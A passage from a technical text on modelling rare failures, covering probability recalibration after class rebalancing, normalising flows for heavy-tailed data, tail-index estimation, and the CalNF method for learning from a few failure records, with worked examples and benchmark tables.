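p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bs)))

When s is the logit, a and b are the calibration intercept and slope from the previous section, used here to correct the model rather than evaluate it. A simpler variant fixes b at 1 and estimates only a. Like the inverse formula, it shifts every logit by a constant, but it estimates that constant from the data.

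Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and starts with each case as its own group, whose average is the outcome, 0 or 1. Wherever a group has a lower average than the group before it, the method merges the two and uses their joint average, repeating this until the averages never decrease. For example, five windows with outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 in order of score get the probabilities 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.

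The number of failures limits the accuracy of all these methods. When failures are rare, the standard error of a (with b fixed) is about 1/√n for n held-out failures. With 20 failures, the corrected odds could be wrong by a factor of about 1.55 in either direction, and with 100, by a factor of about 1.22.

Estimating the slope takes more failures. Its standard error is about 1/(d√n), where n is the number of failures and d is the standard deviation of their scores. If d is 1, estimating the slope to within 0.1 at 95% confidence takes nearly 400 failures, four times as many as the fleet has recorded.

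Isotonic regression needs the most failure data because it estimates each step separately. Estimating five risk levels to within 20% each takes about 500 failures. With 20 failures, it can produce at most 20 different probabilities above zero, and it assigns a probability of exactly zero to every window that scored below the lowest-scoring collision. One later collision among those windows makes the log score infinite.

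A fleet with 20 held-out collisions could reasonably apply the formula first and then use the collisions to check it. If the formula over-corrects eightfold, as it roughly would for the oversampled intensive-care model, the corrected probabilities sum to 2.5 expected collisions. That is far enough below the actual 20 to reveal the error even in this small sample.

The held-out cases must also have the natural base rate. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, randomly sampled 300 published applications of SMOTE and estimated that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting off a test set. Half the cases in such a test set are failures, so an output of 0.91 for a true risk of 0.001 looks perfectly calibrated.

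### What rebalancing gains and what recalibration repairs

Rebalancing and then correcting the probabilities is worthwhile only if it makes the model better at distinguishing failures from non-failures, but in clinical studies it mostly doesn't.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022), the most controlled of these studies, simulated 24 scenarios with 2,000 training sets each. Events made up 30%, 10% or 1% of cases, and each training set had 2,500 or 5,000 records. The study fitted logistic regression with and without a ridge penalty on large weights, then tested each model on 100,000 new cases. The median AUC without correction was never lower than after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE.

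The calibration intercepts of the uncorrected models were between −0.05 and 0.03. At 1% events, rebalancing pushed them to −4.5 or lower, close to the −4.6 given by the odds formula. Re-estimating only the intercept on the original data brought them back to between −0.07 and 0.03. The slopes were still below 1 after SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, after oversampling. They were often below 1 after undersampling too when the model was ordinary logistic regression. In the hardest case, undersampling left about 25 events and 25 non-events to fit 24 predictors, and the ordinary regression failed to converge.

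Carriero, Luijken and colleagues extended the simulations to more flexible models, including random forests, support vector machines and XGBoost, in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (2024; published in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2025). They built 30 models by combining six algorithms with four corrections and a control, and ran them in 18 scenarios with 2,000 datasets each. Models without a correction were always at least as well calibrated as models with one. The corrected models overestimated risk, and recalibration did not always fix this.

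Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues studied random under- and oversampling for the same kind of clinical model in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (2024). Later work cites the paper for the warning that such corrections can miscalibrate predictions.

Andersen and colleagues got much the same result on real patient data. The median change in AUC was −0.002 after oversampling, −0.004 after undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 after SMOTE, while Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The one clear gain in AUC came from predicting low blood sugar in intensive care with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Undersampling 3.7 million readings raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered the area under its precision-recall curve from 0.22 to 0.19. The second measure matters more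 when nearly every alarm is false.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* is more favourable to rebalancing. It compared random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets, which ranged from 768 to 8,000 records and had imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 70.

| Training | Mean ECE | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
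| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

The class weights changed the ECE very little. In theory they should shift the odds as much as undersampling does, so the trees probably fitted the training data closely enough that the weights had little effect.

The paper bases its advice to recalibrate after resampling on the last two rows. They also show that the gain in AUC from SMOTE disappeared, partly because Platt scaling and isotonic regression used 30% of the training data. The comparison lacks a model recalibrated without resampling. Gradient boosting was badly calibrated even on the original data, with an ECE of 0.082, so Platt scaling alone might have done as well.

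On the dataset with a ratio of 70, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. The paper attributes most of this increase to the small training set, which had only about 50 examples left. A control random forest trained on a balanced random subsample of the same size had an ECE of 0.397.

That control can't separate the two causes, because it has both a shifted base rate and a small sample. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would output 50% for every case, giving an ECE of about 0.49 when 1.4% of cases are failures. The small sample surely hurts calibration too, but the shift in base rate alone is big enough to explain an error of this size. Applying the undersampling formula to the 50-example model would have been a better test.

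The two simulation studies and the tree comparison seem to disagree about whether recalibration restores calibration after rebalancing, but they recalibrated differently. Carriero and colleagues estimated only an intercept, using the same validation data on which they measured the result. This makes the average prediction correct by construction, so any remaining error must have been in the slope or shape of the calibration curve. Platt scaling can correct the slope, and isotonic regression can correct any shape that preserves the order of the cases. These methods might therefore have repaired some of the models that Carriero and colleagues could not, although nobody has shown this on their data.

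Platt scaling and isotonic regression cannot restore a ranking that resampling has spoiled, because Platt scaling keeps the order of the cases as long as b is positive and isotonic regression can only create ties. In the data of Andersen and colleagues, SMOTE lowered the AUC of one diabetes model from 0.84 to 0.73. *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification* made balanced image datasets imbalanced to various degrees and found that the best recalibration method varied by dataset.

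### Moving the threshold instead

An engineer who rebalances the data only to catch more failures can get the same effect by lowering the alarm threshold, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A case study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 50%, the model trained on the original data caught 31% of the cancers, with a specificity (the share of benign tumours classified correctly) of 96%. Rebalancing raised the share of cancers caught to 69–75% and lowered specificity to 74–78%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, gave results in the same ranges.

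The threshold should be F/(F + M), as for braking in the first section, where F is the harm of a false alarm and M the harm of a miss. The share of cancers is a convenient threshold but not a principled one. For a collision 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the braking threshold was about 0.1%. If braking prevents only a share e of collisions, M becomes eM, so a car whose brakes avert half of them should brake only when the risk reaches about 0.2%.

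The same threshold works on uncorrected outputs once it has gone through the odds formula:

threshold for a weighted model = wF / (wF + M)

For w = 9,999 and the same costs, the threshold is 0.91. It would be 0.5 only if a miss were 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm.

Net benefit, the measure that van den Goorbergh and colleagues used to compare the models' decisions, builds in these costs:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × F/M) / all cases

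The detector from the first section raised 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. If preventing one collision outweighs 1,000 false alarms, its net benefit is about 85 prevented collisions per million windows. If preventing one collision outweighs only 100 false alarms, the net benefit is about −5, so the car would do better to ignore the detector's alarms. In the ovarian study, the models trained on rebalanced data had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, because they overstated the risk and selected too many women for treatment.

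Lazic (2025), in *A Weighted-Likelihood Framework for Class Imbalance in Bayesian Prediction Models*, defends weighting. On 100 simulated cases, 13 of them in the rare class, weights raised the share of rare cases caught from 15% to 69% and left the AUC at 0.83. They also lowered specificity from 99% to 68% and gave a calibration intercept of −2.00, close to the −1.90 that the odds formula predicts. He argues that the best threshold without weights depends on the imbalance, so it is unknown before the analysis, and that thresholds chosen after fitting a model are often unstable, whereas with weights a threshold of 0.5 is often suitable. He adds that recalibration needs more data than his examples contain.

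This is a fair objection to thresholds tuned on a small dataset to balance the two error rates. It doesn't apply to F/(F + M), which is independent of the base rate and which an engineer can set before seeing any data. Using a threshold of 0.5 after weighting also implies a fixed cost ratio, here 87 to 13, regardless of the disease.

Some uses don't need a probability. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance*, a clinical case study, found that resampling made the models overestimate risk, but argued that they could still be useful where clinicians only need to separate low-risk patients from high-risk ones. Deciding whether a car should brake for a 0.1% risk of collision does require an accurate probability, because that risk has to be weighed against the harm of braking.

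Moving the threshold can't help a model that never learned to recognise the failures. Weights can speed up that learning if training stops early, as in the experiment with rare digits, and weighting followed by a correction may then beat training without rebalancing. The clinical and tabular studies can't settle whether it does for driving. Their most extreme imbalance was 99 to 1, and almost all of their models were regressions or tree ensembles with at most about a hundred inputs. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues expected the miscalibration to persist at lower event rates, but tested none below 1%.

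## Normalising flows and the tails they can represent

The methods so far produce or correct a failure probability for a given state. Someone who wants to know what failures look like needs a density over conditions such as speeds and gaps, and a normalising flow is one way to learn it. A flow draws random noise z, usually from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve), and passes it through an invertible function T to get a data point x = T(z). Because T is invertible, each x comes from exactly one z, and the density of x follows from the density q of the noise:

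density of x = q(z) × |dz/dx|, where z = T⁻¹(x)

The second factor accounts for stretching. Where T is steep, it spreads the same probability over a wider range of x, so the density falls.

Suppose T(z) = 20e^(z/2) turns standard Gaussian noise z into the gap x to the car ahead, in metres. A gap of 10 m comes from z = 2 ln(10/20) = −1.39, where the Gaussian density is 0.153. The slope dz/dx is 2/x, or 0.2 per metre at x = 10. The density of a 10 m gap is therefore 0.153 × 0.2, or about 0.031 per metre.

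With several variables, the slope becomes the determinant of the Jacobian, the table of how each component of z changes with each component of x:

density of x = q(T⁻¹(x)) × |det J(x)|

Training adjusts T to maximise the average logarithm of this density over the recorded examples. To generate a new example, the computer draws fresh noise and applies T.

### One coupling layer

T has to be flexible, easy to invert and cheap to differentiate. Real-NVP, a widely used flow, builds it from coupling layers. With two variables, a layer works as follows:

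1. Copy the first variable unchanged: x₁ = z₁.
2. Feed z₁ into a neural network that outputs a log-scale λ and a shift μ.
3. Rescale and shift the second variable: x₂ = e^λ × z₂ + μ.

To invert the layer, we set z₁ = x₁, run the same network on z₁ to get λ and μ again, and calculate z₂ = (x₂ − μ)e^(−λ). We never have to invert the network. The inverse's Jacobian determinant is e^(−λ).

For example, let z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = −0.5, and suppose the network outputs λ = 0.7 and μ = 2. Then x₂ = 2.01 × (−0.5) + 2 = 0.99. The noise density is 0.130 × 0.352 = 0.0456, and dividing by 2.01 gives a density of 0.0226 at x = (1.5, 0.99). In the next layer, x₂ determines how x₁ changes. A chain of such layers can turn a Gaussian into a distribution with a complicated shape.

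### Why a bounded slope gets extremes wrong

The distribution of a random variable X is heavy-tailed if the average of e^(cX) is infinite for every c > 0, which means roughly that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The standard example is Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Its probability of exceeding a high level x shrinks like x^(−ν), where ν is called the tail index, so a smaller ν means a heavier tail.

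*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2020) proves that a function T with a bounded slope cannot turn Gaussian noise into a heavy-tailed distribution. If the slope never exceeds M, then T(z) is at most T(0) + Mz for positive z. The average of e^(cT(z)) is then finite for any positive c, because the average of e^(cMz) is finite when z is Gaussian. The output is therefore light-tailed, however many layers the flow has.

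The table compares the probability of exceeding a given level under a Student's t distribution with ν = 2, a standard Gaussian, and a Gaussian that a flow has stretched fivefold.

| Level | Student's t, ν = 2 | Gaussian | Gaussian stretched fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.0013 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.0049 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.0012 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
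| 50 | 0.00020 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ |

In a sample of a million values, about 200 would exceed 50 under Student's t, and none would under either Gaussian. Stretching the Gaussian makes moderate values far too common, and its tail probability still eventually falls far below that of Student's t. To reproduce Student's t exactly, T would have to map z = 3 to 19, z = 4 to 126 and z = 5 to 1,321, so its slope would have to keep growing.

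A flow with a large but bounded slope can still approximate a heavy tail up to some level. That may be enough for driving data, because quantities such as closing speed and braking force have physical limits and so can follow a heavy tail only over a limited range. The theorem is a reason for caution when extrapolating beyond the data.

In principle, the theorem need not apply to Real-NVP, because e^λ can grow without limit. Jaini and colleagues found that this unbounded growth made training unstable on heavy-tailed data, so implementations pass λ through a function such as tanh, which caps the slope. Neural spline flows use a flexible curve inside a fixed interval and straight lines outside it, so each spline layer also has a bounded slope.

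To see the effect in practice, Jaini and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a two-variable Student's t with ν = 2 and trained Real-NVP on half of them. They measured tail weight by a coefficient that is larger for heavier tails. It was 0.15 for the Gaussian noise, 0.81 for the target and 0.15 for the trained flow, whether the flow had two, three or five blocks. (In theory the first two values should be 0 and 0.5, so the measurements are rough, but the flow clearly kept the tail of its noise.)

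The scarcity of extremes makes the problem worse. Of 10,000 values from a Student's t with ν = 2, only about 12 exceed 20 and two exceed 50. The training objective is the log score, and errors in the tail barely change a proper score, as explained in the section on checking probabilities. In this experiment, the average log-likelihoods of the true and fitted distributions differed by only 0.13 per sample.

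### Starting from heavier noise

Jaini and colleagues' tail-adaptive flow (TAF) replaces the Gaussian noise with Student's t noise and learns its degrees of freedom, ν, together with the rest of the flow. A flow with bounded slope can then produce heavy tails, because it preserves the heavy tail already in the noise. In the same experiment, with ν initialised at 30 (nearly Gaussian), the flow's tail coefficient rose to 0.80, against the target's 0.81. On five standard datasets, the change slightly improved the likelihood of a simple flow and made almost no difference to a more flexible one.

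A TAF has a single ν for all its variables. Laszkiewicz, Lederer and Fischer (2022), in *Marginal Tail-Adaptive Normalizing Flows*, proved that under mild conditions, if every noise variable is heavy-tailed, every output of such a flow is too. A TAF therefore can't represent data in which some variables are heavy-tailed and others aren't.

The marginal tail-adaptive flow (mTAF) first estimates the tail of each variable in the data. Variables with light tails get Gaussian noise, and the others get Student's t noise, each with its own ν. Each layer can use light-tailed variables to adjust heavy-tailed ones but not the reverse, because adding a heavy-tailed variable to a light-tailed one gives a heavy-tailed sum. The generalised tail-adaptive flow (gTAF) is a looser version that gives every variable its own trainable ν and drops the restriction on mixing.

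The tests of the flows used artificial data with eight variables, one of them heavy-tailed. The table shows the error in the average of the highest 5% of values.

| Flow | Heavy variable, ν = 2 | Light variables, ν = 2 | Heavy variable, ν = 3 | Light variables, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.56 | 0.60 | 12.06 | 0.55 |
| TAF | 4.21 | 0.78 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| gTAF | 2.67 | 1.16 | 2.82 | 1.27 |
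| mTAF | 2.94 | 0.59 | 7.36 | 1.05 |

All three remedies cut the error on the heavy variable at ν = 2. At ν = 3, the simple TAF did best on that variable and mTAF did much worse. Laszkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the restrictions on mixing may be the reason.

In the weather and climate example, the data were 25,000 records of three meteorological quantities at many heights in the atmosphere, 412 variables in all. The average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was −2,101.9 with Gaussian noise, −2,110.6 for TAF, −2,113.5 for gTAF and −2,121.4 for mTAF, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 between runs. For 100 random weighted sums of the variables, every flow matched the averages in the real data, but only mTAF matched their spread and extreme values. One of the quantities, the optical depth of clouds, can't be negative, so its generated values were cut off at zero. The method had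 made both tails heavy when only the upper one should have been.

Giving each variable its own ν does not guarantee that the outputs will have different tail indices. Han, Hwang and Chang (2025) proved in *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* that when a layer with bounded slope mixes independent heavy-tailed variables, the output takes the tail index of the heaviest-tailed variable that influences it. For example, mixing variables with indices of 2 and 5 gives an output with index 2. Since mTAF mixes freely within its heavy-tailed group, the differences between those variables' tails can disappear.

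### Creating the tail in the last layer

Another objection to heavy-tailed noise, made in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (Hickling and Prangle, 2024), is that the flow's neural networks take the noise as input, and they train badly when inputs are occasionally extremely large.

They tested this on a task that didn't involve a flow. They trained a small network on 5,000 examples to predict one of several Student's t inputs, with ν degrees of freedom, plus Gaussian noise. The best possible mean squared error is 1. With five inputs and ReLU activations, the median error was 1.01 at ν = 30, 1.06 at ν = 2 and 3.45 at ν = 1. With 100 inputs, it was 1.15, 1.60 and 336 for the same values of ν.

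Their tail transform flow (TTF) keeps the Gaussian noise and ordinary layers, and adds a last layer that stretches each variable separately. For positive z, with location 0 and scale 1, the layer is

R(z) = (P^(−λ) − 1) / λ, where P is the chance that a standard Gaussian lies further from zero than z

The parameter λ sets the tail weight and corresponds to 1/ν. For λ = 0.5, the layer maps z = 1 to 1.55, z = 2 to 7.4, z = 3 to 36 and z = 4 to 249. Its slope grows without limit, so the bounded-slope theorem doesn't apply, and no network takes the large values as input. Each variable has separate λs for its upper and lower tails. The variables aren't mixed after this layer, so they can keep different tails.

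Hickling and Prangle compared the methods on artificial data in which most variables were independent Student's t noise and the last depended on its neighbour. These are the negative log-likelihoods per variable for 50 variables, with 5,000 samples in each of ten runs:

| Flow | ν = 0.5 | ν = 1 | ν = 2 | ν = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, no tail layer | did not converge | did not converge | 2.02 | 1.47 |
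| gTAF | 7.49 | 2.65 | 1.99 | 1.47 |
| mTAF | 5.22 | 2.62 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| TTF | 3.68 | 2.54 | 1.98 | 1.47 |

TTF has a large advantage only when the tails are extremely heavy, as at ν = 1, where the distribution has no finite mean. At ν = 2, the tail-aware methods are practically tied on this measure. The comparison also gave mTAF the true tail indices, which nobody would know in practice.

They also modelled daily returns of 100 to 300 shares in the S&P 500 index, training on data up to September 2017 and testing on later days. TTF beat the flows with heavy-tailed noise, though its lead over mTAF was small. TTFfix, a two-stage version that estimates the tail weights before training and holds them fixed, did clearly better than TTF.

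A flow with the wrong asymptotic tails can score about as well as one with the right tails. COMET, an older method, also reshapes each variable at the end, and Hickling and Prangle proved that with an ordinary bounded-slope flow its tails are too light to follow a power law. Yet with ten variables at ν = 1 it scored 2.46, against 2.47 for TTF. Hickling and Prangle suggest that the two kinds of tail look similar over the range that the data cover.

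TTF always produces heavy tails, never exactly Gaussian ones, and it doesn't explicitly model tail dependence, the tendency of one variable to be extreme when another is. Tail dependence matters for collisions if the dangerous cases combine, say, a high speed with a very slippery road. A flow could model the extremes of each variable correctly and still badly underestimate how often they coincide.

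### Recent alternatives

Han and colleagues apply a modified TTF layer separately to each component of a mixture, so that different regions of the distribution can have different tails. They fit the flow to a density whose formula is known up to a constant, such as the distribution of a model's unknown parameters in Bayesian statistics. In an analysis of Korean wind speeds, a reliable sampling method gave a 99% interval of −11.2 to −0.3 for one parameter. Their flow gave −11.9 to −0.3, and a flow with Gaussian noise gave −5.9 to −0.3, missing about half of the lower tail. Their method took 0.08 hours, compared with 11.9 hours for the sampling method.

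A simpler idea is to take logarithms of the data before training. If the chance of exceeding x is x^(−ν), the chance that ln(x) exceeds y is e^(−νy), which is a light tail. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) replaces each heavy-tailed value x with ln(1 + |x|), keeping the sign of x, and reverses this after generation. The model is trained on the transformed values by flow matching, in which a network learns to output the velocity that gradually carries each noise point to a data point.

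His benchmark had 10 to 100 variables, 70% of them with power-law tails. With 100 variables, the median error in the average of the top 1% of values was 27% for his method, 68% for TTF, 71% for gTAF and 82% for TTFfix. At a tail index of 2, none of his method's runs exceeded his threshold for catastrophic error, while 1% to 12% of TTF runs and 17% to 33% of gTAF runs did, depending on the number of variables. TTF did better than his method on the Gaussian variables and, with 50 or more variables, slightly better on the joint behaviour of extremes.

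This result partly contradicts Hickling and Prangle's, possibly because they scored densities whereas Pachebat mostly scored generated samples. The methods he lists do not include flow matching without the logarithm, so some of the gain may come from flow matching itself. His method also gives up exact density evaluation and uses a random approximation instead.

Taking logarithms also does not fully avoid the limit set by the bounded-slope theorem. The log-transformed data have an exponential tail, and Han and colleagues restate a result that a function whose slope is bounded in both directions can't turn a Gaussian tail into an exponential one. If Pachebat's network has such a bound, as standard networks do, the tails it generates must eventually be too light, as COMET's are. His errors are small because this happens beyond the levels he measured.

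*Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, flows converge to the correct distribution on heavy-tailed data, and notes that no earlier theorem had guaranteed this.

### Estimating how heavy a tail is

Most of these methods need a tail index, and the usual way to get one is the Hill estimator. It takes the k largest values in the data, uses the next largest as a threshold, and calculates

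1/ν = average over the k values of ln(value / threshold)

If the threshold is 10 and the four values above it are 12, 15, 20 and 40, the average of ln(value/10) is 0.667, so the estimate of ν is 1/0.667, or 1.5.

For an exact power law, the standard error of a tail index ν estimated from k extreme values is about ν/√k. With 20 values and an estimate of 2, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.9. If a quantity exceeds 10 in 0.5% of cases, the extrapolated chance that it exceeds 100 is 0.005 × 10^(−ν), which is 0.00005 if ν is 2. Across the interval for ν, that chance ranges from about 0.0000066 to 0.00038, a factor of nearly 60. Estimating ν to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 100 extreme values.

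Using more values reduces this error but introduces another, because values closer to the middle of the distribution may not follow the power law. Laszkiewicz and colleagues note that no rule for choosing k works in every setting and call robust tail estimation an unsolved problem. Extreme value theory, which a later section covers, requires the same choice of threshold, and *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) criticises its classical methods because that choice is arbitrary.

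The Hill estimate also depends on where zero is placed on the measurement scale. Adding 10 to every value in the example raises the estimate from 1.5 to 2.4, although the true tail index is unchanged. An engineer who measures distance from a car's rear axle instead of its bumper could therefore get a different estimate.

Laszkiewicz and colleagues reduce the risk by using two other estimators to decide whether a tail is heavy. They also treat any variable with a Hill estimate above 10 as light-tailed. Pachebat uses the Hill estimate only to decide whether to take logarithms, which he does when it is below 4. In his artificial data, the power-law variables had Hill estimates of about 1.5 to 2.5 and the Gaussian ones about 6, so the decision was easy. On real financial data the estimate was about 3.7, much closer to the cut-off.

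A fleet with 100 recorded collisions provides far fewer extremes. If the engineer treats the ten highest closing speeds as the tail and estimates a tail index of 2, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2. The fitted distribution has no finite mean at the lower end of that interval and a finite variance at the upper end.

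## Learning what failures look like from a handful of examples

The flows in the previous section learned from thousands of records. After a real breakdown, engineers may have only a few days or seconds of data about it, along with a long record of normal operation. In *Rare Event Modeling with Self-Regularized Normalizing Flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) developed CalNF, a method that uses such data to infer the hidden conditions behind a failure that has already happened.

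The main example is an airline. The records, x, are the actual departure and arrival times of its flights, and the known circumstances, y, are the schedule. The hidden conditions, z, include how long aircraft queue at each airport and how many aircraft each airport has in the morning. A simulator gives the probability of the observed x for any z and y.

CalNF uses the simulator in reverse, to get from the observed delays to a distribution over the hidden conditions, which statisticians call a posterior. A flow, q(z), represents the posterior, and training maximises

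score = average, over the records and over z drawn from q, of [ln p(x, z; y) − ln q(z)]

This is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The first term is high when q gives high probability to conditions that are plausible in themselves and make the records likely. The second term keeps q from shrinking to a single best guess.

An exact posterior adds up the evidence from all the records, so it narrows as they accumulate. The published formula averages the evidence instead, so the best q is only about as narrow as one typical record would justify. The width of q is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain an engineer should be after seeing all the records.

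### Why a flexible model memorises the failures

Suppose an airport has four recorded failure days, with average runway delays of 10, 14, 19 and 30 minutes. A model that can represent any density whose slope never exceeds 1 fits these records best by putting a narrow triangular peak on each one. Each peak extends half a minute on either side of the record and holds a quarter of the probability. The model therefore gives zero probability to a delay of 12 minutes, although 12 lies between two recorded values.

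Dawson and colleagues' first lemma describes how unstable such a fit is. If N records are far enough apart for their peaks not to overlap, replacing one record with another moves the learned distribution by

distance between the two records / N

The lemma measures this movement by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the 30-minute day had been a 50-minute day, a quarter of the probability would have to move 20 minutes, so the distance would be 5 minutes. With 100 records, the distance would be 0.2 minutes.

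The lemma is stated for a different version of the distance, the square root of the average squared distance travelled. With that version, the change in the example is 10 minutes, because the movement shrinks only with the square root of N. The instability is therefore somewhat worse than the lemma states.

Bootstrapping is a common remedy for unstable models. The engineer draws many new datasets from the original records, with replacement, trains a model on each and averages the models. The second lemma shows that this doesn't help here. A record's weight in each resampled dataset is proportional to how often it appears there, so on average it is 1/N. With enough models, the average therefore has the same four peaks as one model trained on the original records. (The averaged peaks are slightly blurred because a repeated record gets a wider peak, which the published proof ignores.) None of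 the models gives any probability to a delay of 12 minutes, so neither does their average.

Both lemmas assume that training finds the best possible fit. Real networks stop short of that and smooth over some of the gaps, so averaging may help more in practice than the lemma suggests.

The other common remedy is a penalty that pulls the failure distribution towards the normal one. The engineer first trains a flow on the normal records, then trains a second on the failures to maximise

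score on the failures − β × KL divergence from the normal distribution

The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. In the simplest case, both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, with normal delays centred on 10 minutes and the failure records on 30. The best centre for the failure distribution is (30 + 10β)/(1 + β), which is about 28 minutes for β = 0.1, 20 for β = 1 and 12 for β = 10. Four records give very little guidance on which β is right. If failures happen under very different conditions, a large β is a mistake because it pulls the failure distribution strongly towards normal.

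### One flow with several labels

CalNF borrows from both remedies. It uses resampled datasets, but a single flow learns all of them together with the normal data:

1. Draw K random subsets of the failure records. Each has as many records as the original set, drawn with replacement, so some repeat and others are missing.
2. Give each subset a label made of K numbers. With K = 5, the first subset gets (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the second gets (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and so on. The normal records get (0, 0, 0, 0, 0).
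3. Train one flow that takes the label as an extra input, so that each label produces its own distribution over the hidden conditions.
4. Search for the label c whose distribution best fits all the failure records together.

The loss has four parts:

loss = −(average score of the subsets, each under its own label) − (score of the normal records under the zero label) − (score of all the failure records under c) + β × (sum of the KL divergences between the subsets' distributions)

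Here β penalises differences between the subsets, not distance from normal operation. The subsets all come from the same records, so any differences between their distributions are due to chance, and the penalty discourages the flow from learning them.

Dawson and colleagues describe the search for the label c as a final step, with the flow's parameters frozen. In their algorithm, though, every training step updates the flow and then c, whose five entries all start at 0.2. The flow also trains on the full set of failure records through the third part of the loss. Fitting the failures therefore changes the flow's parameters as well as c, so the protection against memorising has to come mostly from the random subsets, the penalty and the normal data.

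Giving a flow an intermediate label is different from averaging separate models. Suppose one subset leads to runway delays around 20 minutes and another to delays around 40. Averaging two models, one fitted to each subset, gives a distribution with peaks near 20 and 40 minutes. If the flow responds smoothly to the label, a label halfway between the two can instead give a single peak somewhere in between.

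A theorem limits how far the failure distribution can be from the normal one. If changing the label by some amount moves every output of the flow by at most L times that amount, then

Wasserstein distance between the normal and failure distributions ≤ L × length of c

The proof passes the same noise through the flow twice, once with the zero label and once with c, which pairs every normal output with a failure output at most L × (length of c) away. The starting label has length 0.45, and a subset's label has length 1.

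Dawson and colleagues call this an implicit pull towards normal behaviour. The pull may be weak because nothing in the loss directly limits L or the length of c, and training can increase both. The theorem also doesn't show that the resulting distance is the right one.

"Calibrated" in CalNF's name refers to tuning the label c, not to calibration in the sense of the earlier sections, where predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. An engineer can't check CalNF for that kind of calibration because it doesn't give the probability that a failure will happen.

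### Four benchmarks

The tests compared CalNF with three other ways of training a flow on few failures: the KL penalty, a penalty based on the Wasserstein distance, and an ensemble that averaged five flows. CalNF used K = 5 and β = 1 throughout.

- The toy problem has two variables, with 1,000 normal points along one arc and 20 failure points along another.
- The seismic problem is to infer the density of the ground on a 10 × 10 grid from simulated waves at nine receivers. It has 100 normal records and four failure records.
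- The drone problem uses real flights of an unmanned aircraft, some of them with a disabled control surface. The hidden conditions are 21 numbers that describe how the aircraft turns in response to commands. The flows trained on ten normal flights and 58 time steps from one failure flight, and the test was a second failure flight.
- The flight-delay problem covers the four busiest airports of Southwest Airlines, with nine normal days and four days from its breakdown in December 2022. The test used four other days from the breakdown.

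The table gives the average ELBO on failure records held out from training, where higher is better. The columns have different scales.

| Method | Toy | Seismic | Drone | Flight delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | −3.22 | 44.7 | 2.87 | −2.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | −2.03 | 44.7 | 3.26 | −2.23 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | −1.04 | 44.3 | 3.02 | −2.23 |
| Wasserstein penalty, best β | −1.67 | 36.7 | −1.54 | −5.80 |
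| Ensemble | −0.84 | 46.1 | 6.65 | −2.23 |
| CalNF | −0.90 | 46.4 | 7.55 | −2.11 |

Dawson and colleagues claim that CalNF did better than the other methods on all the problems, but the ensemble scored slightly higher on the toy problem. An ensemble trained without normal data also scored −2.07 on the flight delays, slightly better than CalNF.

CalNF's clearest lead is on the drone, where it beat the ensemble by 0.90. Across four training runs, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.60 for CalNF and 0.98 for the ensemble, so the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors. The runs differed only in their random starting values. The experiment used one failure flight for training and one for testing, so it can't show how much the scores would vary from one failure to another.

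The drone's equations are linear in the 21 unknown numbers, so ordinary Bayesian regression would also have been a natural comparison, but the table includes only flows.

For the seismic problem, the images of the inferred ground are more convincing than the scores. Dawson and colleagues report that only CalNF recovered the correct shape from four failure records.

The KL penalty's results give only limited support to the claim that β is hard to choose. A hundredfold change in β made a large difference on the toy problem but almost none on the other three, where the penalty did worse than CalNF at every β tested.

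Another experiment used images, with all the training pictures of one class as normal data and 64 pictures of another class as failures. On CIFAR-10, the loss on new pictures of the rare class was 148.6 bits per dimension for a single flow, 85.9 for an ensemble and 23.3 for CalNF (lower is better). CalNF greatly reduced the overfitting but did not eliminate it, since a model that gave every possible picture the same probability would have a loss of at most 8 bits per dimension.

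### Which parts of the method matter

Dawson and colleagues also removed one component at a time and repeated the benchmarks.

| Version | Toy | Seismic | Drone | Flight delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CalNF | −0.90 | 46.3 | 6.95 | −2.01 |
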